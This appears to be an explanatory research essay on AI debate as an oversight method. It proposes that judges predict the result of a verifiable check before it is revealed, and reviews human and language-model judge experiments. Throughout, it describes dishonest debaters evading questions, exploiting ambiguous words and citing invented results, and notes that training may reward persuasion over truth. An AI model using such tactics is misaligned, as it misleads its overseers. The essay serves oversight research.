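# Debate protocols that ask the judge to predict a verifiable check before revealing it

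## What problem is the prediction step meant to solve?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker language model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method, and researchers have since tried it with people and with language models in both roles. The prediction step is a possible addition. During the debate, one side names a test that is easy to run and bears on the question, such as a short calculation or a few lines of code, and the judge writes down a prediction of the result before seeing it.

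In the original version, both debaters see the question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, after which the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not research every destination, but can follow this one line of objections to its end.

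The verdict matters mostly as a training signal. A developer would run many debates and reward the winner each time, so that the models learn to answer in whatever way wins. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast host Filan (2021) that a single transcript is weak evidence, because it is informative only if the losing side raised all the objections it should have. The hope is that a model trained long enough to win debates ends up giving correct answers. That depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Training favours honesty if the honest debater (the one defending the correct answer) usually beats the dishonest debater (the one defending a wrong answer), and otherwise favours whatever persuades judges.

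Counting primes shows why someone might believe the claim. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. That debater must then give separate counts for 1 to 10 and 11 to 20, at least one of which must be wrong. The honest debater picks a half with a wrong count, and that half is split in the same way. After a few rounds the two sides disagree about a single number, such as 9, and the judge can check whether it is prime without knowing anything about the other nineteen. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for ranges far too large to count through. They also prove a general version, in which perfect play allows a judge limited to quick computations (polynomial time) to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

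Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate in the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews. Where the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate has an advantage when debaters can quote from a text that the judge has not seen, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites smaller gains in a set of tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. So debate seems to do best when someone can show the judge hard evidence.

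### When the right answer sounds wrong

Debate assumes that the judge will recognise the truth once the dispute is narrow enough, but Irving and colleagues were not sure of this. Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob has a sound reply, but it relies on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. People tend to rate an argument more by whether it fits what they already think than by whether the conclusion follows, which psychologists call belief bias. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language introduction to the paper of the same name, acknowledges that judges may "believe whatever they want to believe".

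When the judge starts out with the wrong opinion, the dishonest debater has an advantage. The dishonest debater only has to give a plausible reason for what the judge already believes, while the honest debater has to change the judge's mind, often using concepts that are new to the judge.

Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies but tested none of them, including polling more than one judge, finding people less prone to the bias, training judges, and identifying which questions people judge badly. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) wrote that there had still been little empirical work on cognitive biases in this kind of oversight. A few recent experiments, however, have measured what happens to judges who start out wrong.

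### The OpenAI physics debates

The best-documented case of this problem comes from a team at OpenAI that spent the second half of 2019 running debates with people playing the AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between two people who understood the physics, in front of a judge who did not. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions were short puzzles from L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*, which require a good grasp of the concepts but little mathematics. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

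In the earliest debates run by Barnes and colleagues, the two sides exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but the workers tended to rush. The team then switched to better judges, who could question the debaters directly. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably get the answer right. The team gives no success rates for these debates, so its diagnosis is useful but based on observation rather than measurement.

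The first problem they identified was evasion. In theory, the honest debater can steer the exchange towards the flaw in the other side's case, as in the prime-counting game. In free text, the dishonest debater kept avoiding this by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or complaining that they were too vague to answer. In one debate about floating ice, the honest side asked whether the water level would still be the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest side asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question to regain control of the conversation. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered. The dishonest debater could also break the problem down in the wrong way at the outset, so that the overall argument would mislead even if every later claim was true.

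Barnes thought more careful reading would not have fixed this. Barnes told Filan that when two physicists discuss a problem the listener doesn't understand, each says the other has made a mistake, and the listener cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into.

One of the team's example questions shows how this happens. An ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same?

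The water level stays the same when the ice melts, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. Suppose 100 cubic centimetres of ice, weighing about 92 grams, surrounds a 20-cubic-centimetre bubble. The cube has a volume of 120 cubic centimetres but displaces only 92 cubic centimetres of water, so the rest of it sticks out. When it melts, it becomes 92 grams of water, which fill the same 92 cubic centimetres. The bubble only makes the cube float higher. The University of Illinois' *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (2007) gives the same reasoning for ice without a bubble, but adds that melting ice cools the water, which then shrinks very slightly.

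People can give quite good arguments for wrong answers to this puzzle. In *Icebergs in Baths*, a physics forum thread, a user called neorich had already read the book's answer to a version with icebergs but still thought the water level should fall. neorich argued that the air in the bubble has weight, so it must displace some water, and that when the ice melts the air escapes and adds nothing to the bath. But the surrounding atmosphere also pushes up on the extra volume that the bubble gives the iceberg, with a force equal to the bubble's weight, so the two effects cancel. Other users needed several replies to sort this out, even though neorich wanted to understand.

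A dishonest debater at OpenAI argued for the opposite mistake, claiming that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. Barnes and colleagues trace the trick to the words "the iceberg", which mean the ice alone when the honest debater challenges the claim that displacement increases, but the ice together with the air when the challenge is to the spilling. The honest debater can point this out, but this is difficult to do in a few short statements and did not work reliably in practice.

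The team responded by tightening the rules for debaters. Later debates examined one disputed claim at a time, and each side could question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew where the argument was heading. (Human debaters had to approximate this.) These rules make it harder for a debater to shift position, but they don't change the judge's own first impression.

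### The proposal

The prediction step is aimed at that first impression. A check is a step that takes little effort and whose result a trusted procedure can establish during the debate, such as running code, doing a calculation, running a simulation, or finding a quotation in its source. The debater who proposes a check is its caller. In the prediction step, the judge records what they expect the check to show before seeing the result. In the ice-cube debate, the honest debater might call for a calculation of the volume of water that the floating cube displaces and the volume that it melts into. A judge who feels sure that the bubble matters predicts that the two volumes will differ, but they are equal. The first claimed benefit is that a failed prediction shows the judge, during the debate, that intuition is unreliable on this question. The second is that nobody can reinterpret a recorded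 prediction afterwards. Without one, the same judge could see two equal volumes, decide that this was to be expected, and go on believing that the water level changes.

The first benefit resembles one of the 2018 remedies, knowing which questions people judge badly, except that here the judge would find out one question at a time. The judge can benefit without understanding buoyancy, but only by drawing the right lesson, and one failed prediction gives little guidance on how far to distrust one's intuition or whether to trust the caller more.

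The only experiment that Irving and colleagues ran offers a partial precedent for the second benefit. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. With four pixels in total, the honest side won 59.7% of the time when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and 85.2% when the liar had to name one false digit at the start and stick to it. The prediction step would commit the judge instead of the liar, and whether that would help as much is an open question. There is at least one reason to want the judge to commit. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. A recorded prediction leaves less room for framing a result after it appears, though a debater can still frame the check beforehand.

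Trusted evidence has long been part of debate. Irving and colleagues observed that two sides cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. But designers of debates have often left checks out. The OpenAI physics team wanted questions that debaters could answer from understanding, and it had problems with a puzzle about slinkies because videos clearly showed what happens but nobody could find a good explanation of why. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI judges, includes a judge prompt stating that no one has access to code execution, search or a calculator. Anyone with a freezer can settle the ice-cube question by melting an ice cube, which leaves little to debate. The prediction step would matter more for questions that a check can settle only in part.

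This procedure is a proposal that combines parts people have tested separately. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure, in which a debater calls for a check, the judge predicts its result, and the result then enters the debate. Teachers have long asked students to predict the result of a demonstration before watching it. In debate research, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) both had judges state an opinion and a confidence level before the arguments began, but the opinion was about the disputed claim itself, and no check followed.

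The closest experiment, reported in the 2026 online post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, had discouraging results. The debates were about invented countries that the debaters had read about and the judge had not. The judge could ask a few yes-or-no questions of another model that had the text. The dishonest debater's win rate rose from 1.9% with no questions to 8.8% with one question for the stronger of two judges, and from 18.6% to 21.4% for the weaker. Sometimes the model with the text wrongly rejected a true statement by the honest debater. In other cases the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, heard that it was true, and sided with that debater. The judges made no predictions. In those cases, writing down beforehand what a "yes" would imply about the disputed question might have helped them notice that it implied nothing. Predicting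 only the answer probably would not have helped, because a judge who predicted "yes" would have been right.

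## Do judges who start out wrong change their minds in debates today?

In two recent experiments, researchers asked judges for their answer before and after a debate, and between a third and a half of those who began with the wrong answer ended with the right one. About as many did so in consultancy, even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer roughly half the time. Debate's main advantage was that fewer judges gave up a right answer.

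### Claims about COVID-19

The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had firm opinions about the pandemic. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each session dealt with one of 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The judge first marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then spent three rounds reading and questioning either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, before answering again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

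Mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics' accuracy rose with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. Debate's final lead over consultancy was statistically significant among mainstream judges (15.2 points) but not among sceptics (4.7 points, p = 0.2).

Debate also made the judges' confidence more trustworthy, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Both starting scores were above 0.25, so before hearing any arguments, the judges would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

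The study's design may make debate look more effective than it is. The researchers ran the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were only slightly more accurate at the start (63.2% against 61.4%), but careful and practised readers may benefit more from arguments in any format.

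Comparing sceptics with mainstream judges is also a weaker test of how judges who start out wrong respond to debate than it appears. Sceptics started only about two points behind mainstream judges in the debates, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor guide to whether they were wrong on a particular claim.

### Technologies that few people know

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* ties the general belief more closely to the disputed claim. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes, and wrote a true and a false general statement about each, then matching pairs of narrower statements. For example, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. Someone who thinks that nobody ever built a reliable supersonic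 aircraft will tend to believe instead that the country merely funded research into such flights.

The study had 507 human judges split across five versions of the experiment, and each judge saw one debate or consultancy. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

The main result comes from 92 of the 507 judges, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who had a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate of the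 effect than the first group's 16-point rise.

The most relevant judges here are the 45 in the first group who held the false general belief. Before the debate, 20.0% of them chose the right specific statement, and afterwards 44.4% did. The improvement is large but not statistically significant on its own, and their accuracy was still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Voting did not solve this problem. Sorting judges of the same debate into groups of three and taking the majority answer raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, but groups in which most members held the false general belief reached only 41.7%.

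The researchers also tested whether a correction carries over to a related question by asking 89 judges, after the debate, about a different statement on the same technology. For example, a judge who had read about US policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterwards. Judges who answered the same question twice ended at nearly the same level, which the team takes as a sign that corrections carry over. The evidence is thin, because the margin of error on 58.4% runs from 49% to 67% and the second question may have been easier. Carry-over matters for the prediction step because a judge whose prediction fails has to apply the lesson to something other than the check.

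### Who changed their minds

Accuracy can rise because judges who start out wrong switch to the right answer or because judges who start out with the right answer keep it. The two studies report percentages in enough detail to calculate how many judges did each.

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
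| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Technology claims, debate (first group) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technology claims, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting wrong judges. Its lead came from the right-hand column.

The consultancy figures hide a large split. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a consultant who argued for the truth corrected 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, far more than debate did. When the consultant argued for the judge's own mistake, 81% of these judges stayed wrong. A debate always has somebody on hand to defend the mistake, which may be why it corrects fewer people than an honest consultant. (Of course, a developer who knew which consultants were honest would not need a judge.)

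In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected 62% of the wrong judges who started with low confidence (up to 40), but only 33% of those who started very confident (70 or more). Consultancy corrected 42% of the very confident group, though the difference could be due to chance. The prediction step is meant for these very confident judges, whom debate corrected least often.

### Language models as judges

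*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tested language models on the same debates. Most of the models already knew the facts, which left little to correct. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so reading the debates erased the benefit of what it already knew.

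To get judges that started out wrong, the researchers wrote the false general belief into the model's instructions. Debate then helped some models and hurt others:

| Judge instructed to hold the false belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
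| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Of the five models, only GPT-5.2 benefited significantly from debate when it had no assigned belief, and it did worst when it had one. We may learn little from this about real mistaken beliefs, because the researchers instructed each model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons. They accept that some of the differences may come from how models handle this conflict.

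The small open models had a more basic problem with the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B responded mostly to that order. It was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second.

### Looking things up after hearing an answer

In the third study, people could check facts for themselves. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability at three points: before any help, after reading an answer from GPT-4, and after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew the AI was usually but not always right (its actual accuracy was 75%). Half also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

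The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Neither group was more accurate than the AI alone. For questions the AI had got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, people on average became surer of the AI's answer after spending 20 minutes trying to verify it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research did have some value. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that fits what one already believes. Many participants said they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

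That reasoning has some merit. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should then go from 75% to about 82% confidence in the answer, and someone who finds one should drop to about 43%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall to about 66%. Whatever the numbers, research should on average make people less sure of wrong answers if they weigh what they find correctly. Since the participants became more sure, they were probably reading too much into a search that found nothing, or taking irrelevant facts as support.

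The last 39 participants also became more confident in the AI's wrong answers, even though they earned a $15 bonus for almost every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues had ten other people research the same questions without an AI answer to start from. They were right 73% of the time, the same as the participants who had the AI's help, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people is too few to conclude much, but seeing the AI's answer first gave no great advantage.

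Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-turn debate. The closest experiment is an earlier one in which 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about four questions each, and half of them first read one short argument for each answer. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They did help when the AI was wrong, but the team found this effect in an exploratory analysis and had not predicted it in that form. People who read the arguments also moved less towards the AI's answer in general, which made them somewhat less well calibrated because the AI was usually right. The team recommends that future studies look separately at judges whose first belief is wrong.

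### What the judges never had to predict

All three teams asked judges only about the final answer, never about what a particular piece of evidence would show. Their studies give a baseline for the prediction step but don't test it.

The COVID-19 debaters could cite sources, some reliable and some misinformation, but the judges had to go by what the debaters said about those sources. In the technology debates, the researchers told judges not to look anything up.

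Participants who answered the Lojban questions came closer. One question asked for a translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the AI suggested looking up the words *klaku* and *krixa*. Looking up a word in a dictionary is an easy check, but nobody had to predict the result first. One participant who had found nothing against a wrong answer wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Predicting what the search would turn up if the AI was right, and if it was wrong, might have shown that person that finding nothing was weak evidence for the answer.

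Of the 448 COVID-19 debates, 134 ended with the wrong verdict, and in 91 of those the judge had been wrong from the start. The same was true of 35 of the 39 wrong verdicts in the first group of technology debates. If the prediction step corrected every one of these judges and misled nobody else, accuracy would rise from 70% to about 90% in the COVID-19 debates and from 58% to about 96% in that group of technology debates. If it corrected half of them, accuracy would rise to about 80% and 77%.

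Even half is optimistic, because it assumes that every disputed claim has a usable check and that the judge's mistake always leads to a wrong prediction.

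## How would such a debate run, step by step?

The protocol below is one way to fit checks and predictions into a debate. The reasons given for each step still need testing. The protocol begins after both debaters have made their opening arguments and the judge has written down how probable each answer seems.

1. The caller names a check, says exactly how to carry it out, and lists the results it could have. Without such a list, a debater could ask for something vague and then claim that whatever came out was the result they had in mind.
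2. The opponent may object to the wording, and the caller either changes it or defends it in a sentence or two. This is the time to catch a loaded question or a word with two meanings. The opponent cannot block the check, because a dishonest debater would then block every good one.
3. Both debaters file the result they expect, and what each possible result would mean for the debated question. This makes it harder to treat every result as good news, and it exposes a check that has no bearing on the dispute. They file at the same time so that neither can copy the other.
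4. The judge files a sealed prediction with a short reason. Nobody else can read it yet, and the judge can no longer change it, so a judge who is wrong cannot decide afterwards that the result was obvious. The reason helps to tell a lucky guess from real understanding.
5. A trusted executor carries out the check. This might be an isolated computer that runs code, a program that looks for a quotation in its source, or a person with a measuring jug. The debaters never handle the result, so they cannot make one up.
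6. The executor shows everyone the result next to all three predictions. The judge doesn't have to remember who expected what, and no debater can misreport it.
7. Each debater explains the result in a short statement. A judge who sees a surprising number without knowing the reason for it may draw the wrong lesson.
8. The judge revises the probability of each answer. Otherwise the judge could notice the result, find it interesting, and carry on as before.

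Some of these rules already exist in other forms. In the OpenAI physics debates, Barnes and colleagues had both sides write their arguments simultaneously because they worried that going first or last might be an advantage. A debater who received an objection had to concede it or stake the debate on it. The judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where nobody has any tools, show why an executor is needed. They warn that a debater might cite non-existent results as facts, and tell the judge to reject a solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it.

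*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses the most similar theoretical protocol, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One side goes through a long computation and states, at each point, how probable the next bit of output is. The other side can dispute any of these claims. A verifier then settles that claim with the help of a trusted source, and whoever was right about it wins the whole debate. If the other side disputes nothing, the first side wins. In the protocol this section describes, the debate instead continues after the check, because many useful checks don't settle who is right.

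### The ice cube again

Suppose an ice cube floating in a glass contains 90 grams of ice and a bubble of 10 cubic centimetres. The honest debater says the water level will stay the same when the cube melts. The dishonest debater says it will fall, because the bubble takes up 10 cubic centimetres of room in the water and that room disappears when the air escapes. The judge finds this argument convincing.

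The honest debater asks for a calculation of the volume of water that the floating cube displaces and the volume of water it becomes when it melts. The water level falls if the first volume is larger, stays the same if they are equal, and rises if the second is larger.

The dishonest debater can object that "the cube" is unclear. The objection is fair, because the double meaning of "the iceberg" caused trouble at OpenAI. Barnes and colleagues suggested asking the dishonest side whether displacement meant the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the ice. Here the caller can remove the ambiguity in advance by writing "the ice and the bubble together".

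A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes what it is supposed to prove. It uses the rule that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and a judge who doubts that rule has no reason to trust the answer. The caller could then switch to a measurement. The executor fills a bowl to the brim, lowers the cube in gently, and weighs the water that spills over. The spilled water should weigh 90 grams if the honest debater is right and 100 grams if the bubble also takes up room, a difference that a kitchen scale can detect.

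Suppose the dishonest debater accepts the calculation. The honest debater files a prediction of 90 and 90 cubic centimetres. The dishonest debater can file 100 and 90, which fits the story about the bubble but will turn out to be wrong, or file 90 and 90, which concedes the debate. The judge predicts 100 and 90, "because the bubble takes up space under the water".

The executor divides the floating ice cube's 90 grams by water's density of 1 gram per cubic centimetre and finds that the cube displaces 90 cubic centimetres of water. The meltwater also weighs 90 grams, so it fills the same volume.

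The honest debater can see from the judge's written reason which idea to correct. The bubble only makes the cube float higher, with 18 cubic centimetres out of the water instead of about 8. The dishonest debater can still say that the calculation left something out, but will have to explain why they didn't raise it when they had the chance.

This is a deciding check, meaning that its result answers the debated question. Equal volumes mean that the water level does not change. A judge who trusts the calculation would reach the right verdict without predicting anything, so the prediction matters mainly for a judge who is inclined to explain the result away or who must later judge another question about floating objects.

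### A check that settles only part of the dispute

A partial check makes one answer more likely without settling the question. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a change to a company's code speeds up its service for customers. The new version keeps recent results in memory to reuse them. The dishonest debater says this makes the service faster. The honest debater says it makes no real difference, because customers rarely ask for the same thing twice.

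The dishonest debater asks for one run of a benchmark, a standard performance test. The executor will send the same 10,000 requests to the old and new versions and compare their average response times. The debaters agree on three possible results: the new version is at least 5% faster, at least 5% slower, or somewhere in between. When the benchmark is run, the new version is 12% faster.

In this case the prediction step would make things worse. A judge who had predicted no difference might well switch to the dishonest debater's side, because the prediction failed and the caller was right.

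As a safeguard, the judge can compare the result with what both debaters filed. The honest debater had also expected the new version to be at least 5% faster, and had written that the benchmark repeats the same few hundred requests, which favors a program that stores its answers. Since both debaters expected this result, it gives the judge no reason to prefer either of them. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to accept any claim both debaters agreed on. Under that rule, the executor could have skipped this run and saved the check for a claim the debaters disputed.

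The honest debater might then ask the executor to replay an hour of real customer traffic. Now the predictions differ, because the dishonest debater expects at least a 5% improvement and the honest debater expects less. In the replay, the new version is 1% faster. This is evidence for the honest debater, but that hour may have been unusual, or another program may have slowed down one of the runs. How much the judge should shift toward the honest debater depends on how probable the result was if each debater is right.

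With partial checks, then, the judge's prediction is safest when the debaters have filed theirs as well. Such filings have a precedent in science.

### Rival scientists who registered their predictions

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and record each side's predictions before collecting data. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term in the 1980s, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023).

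Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a key part. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how a network of brain cells influences itself, and that this network is probably towards the back of the brain.

*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for the contest before the results came out. Leading supporters of both theories endorsed the predictions, and six laboratories with no stake in either theory were to run the tests. The plan also specified which outcomes would count for a theory, which would count against it, and which would be negative but less conclusive because the methods might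 be to blame.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the results of the first experiment. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Thirty-four of them were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

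| What the test measured | Workspace supporters expected | Integrated information supporters expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | The prefrontal cortex should reveal it | The back of the brain should reveal it best | Both revealed the type of picture, but only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| Activity while the picture is visible | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | Only the first burst at the front, and lasting activity at some places at the back |
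| Which areas work in step | A brief link between the front and specialised visual areas | A lasting link among areas at the back | Neither, on the measure chosen in advance |

The most serious problem for workspace theory was the missing second burst. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded the predicted pattern. The same analysis detected it at 10 electrodes in visual areas, so the method could pick it up. The most serious problem for integrated information theory was the absence of the predicted link among areas at the back of the brain. Its supporters could explain their result more easily, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that this test needed, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Using a different measure, which it had not chosen in advance, the team did find brief links of the kind that workspace supporters expected.

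The two sides disagreed about what the results meant. When the team announced them in 2023, Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, told the audience that they corroborated the theory's overall claim. She thought the missing link might be "due to sampling limitations". Stanislas Dehaene, the main architect of workspace theory, suspected that there was no second burst because the participants had let their minds wander. Kahneman had warned the project leaders about this. According to Quanta Magazine, he had found that when scientists face an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to accommodate it.

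The *Nature* paper gave each side space for its own interpretation and left the verdict to readers. A later reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argues that the experiment confirmed several key predictions of workspace theory. It adds that the theory's most central predictions concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, which can't be tested with clearly visible pictures alone. An October 2026 review, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact.

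The objection about visible pictures was available from the start, because under the 2023 plan the first experiment would use only visible pictures and a second would compare seen with unseen ones. In a debate, the judge could give less weight to an objection that a debater could have raised before the check but didn't. Banning late objections completely would go too far, since an honest debater may notice a real flaw only after seeing the result.

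Disagreement after the results seems normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations and asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured the other side. People whose theories had done well may have been more likely to reply, and the survey included nobody who had abandoned a project.

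AI debaters would probably concede even less often, because their training rewards winning, but the protocol doesn't need them to concede. In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), a neuroscientist recalls that Kahneman thought adversarial collaborations could be worthwhile even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because other people might. In a debate, the judge is one of those other people. The consciousness project doesn't show how well this works, because only the theorists registered predictions.

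Debaters should probably file how confident they are in each prediction, as well as the direction of the result they expect. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from an adversarial collaboration called INTREPID, explains that an experiment may test one theory directly, while supporters of other theories need extra assumptions to predict anything and so have low confidence in their predictions. If debaters file their confidence, the judge can see when a failed prediction should count for less. A dishonest debater could exploit this by claiming to be unsure every time, though that may make them less convincing.

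Some projects have also fixed numbers in advance. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, researchers who disagreed about why students support such restrictions worked with an impartial referee. One side registered 20% as the level of support that would count as a problem, a figure the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary. The 5% line in the benchmark example is too, but both debaters accepted it before they knew which side it would help.

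Ferrante and colleagues had no agreed formula for combining their many results, and they wrote that the field urgently needs one. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes the statistical scheme that INTREPID has chosen for this purpose. In several tests planned in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a follow-up in monkeys and mice to the *Nature* study, the researchers will collect data until the data are at least ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A debate over a noisy benchmark also needs a stopping rule, or the caller could keep asking for another run until one came out in their favor.

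### Who may call checks, and how many?

The protocol lets debaters call checks because they know more than the judge about where the other side's case is weak. The judge could call them instead, but this worked poorly in the experiment on invented countries.

There is also some theoretical support for leaving the choice to debaters. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Alice defends a claim, and if it is wrong, Bob finds a flawed part of it for the human judge to look at. The paper proves that Bob can win with near certainty by honestly following fixed instructions, whatever Alice does. In an earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways. But the human still has to recognise the flaw Bob points to. The physics debates suggest that this can be hard, so a check could help at that point.

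The main argument against letting debaters choose the checks is that they will choose ones that suit them. Scientists do something similar, perhaps without meaning to. Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, reviewed more than 400 consciousness experiments and found that an experiment's design alone was usually enough to predict which theory it would support, according to Quanta Magazine. Allowing objections to a check's wording gives some protection, as does letting the other debater call a check in return.

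That is one reason to give each debater a separate allowance of checks instead of a single check for the whole debate. A reader of the OpenAI write-up noticed the same problem with cross-examination, in which one side questions an earlier copy of the other. If the rules allow it only once, a dishonest team might use it as early as possible just to stop the honest team from using it.

More checks give the honest debater more chances to show where the other side is wrong, and several partial checks together can be convincing when one is not. But they also take up the judge's time: if each check takes two minutes to read, predict and think about, two per side would use eight of the ten minutes the OpenAI team wanted to allow. One check per side seems a sensible place to start, perhaps with another allowed when both debaters turn out to expect the same result.

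Experimenters could also make the test of the prediction step deliberately hard by letting the dishonest debater call for the first check, or the only one. Barnes and colleagues similarly let the dishonest debater decide which disputed objection the debaters pursued, because they had not worked out who should decide. If judges in such a test still did better than judges without checks, the rules would probably also work under easier conditions.

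### May the caller already know the result?

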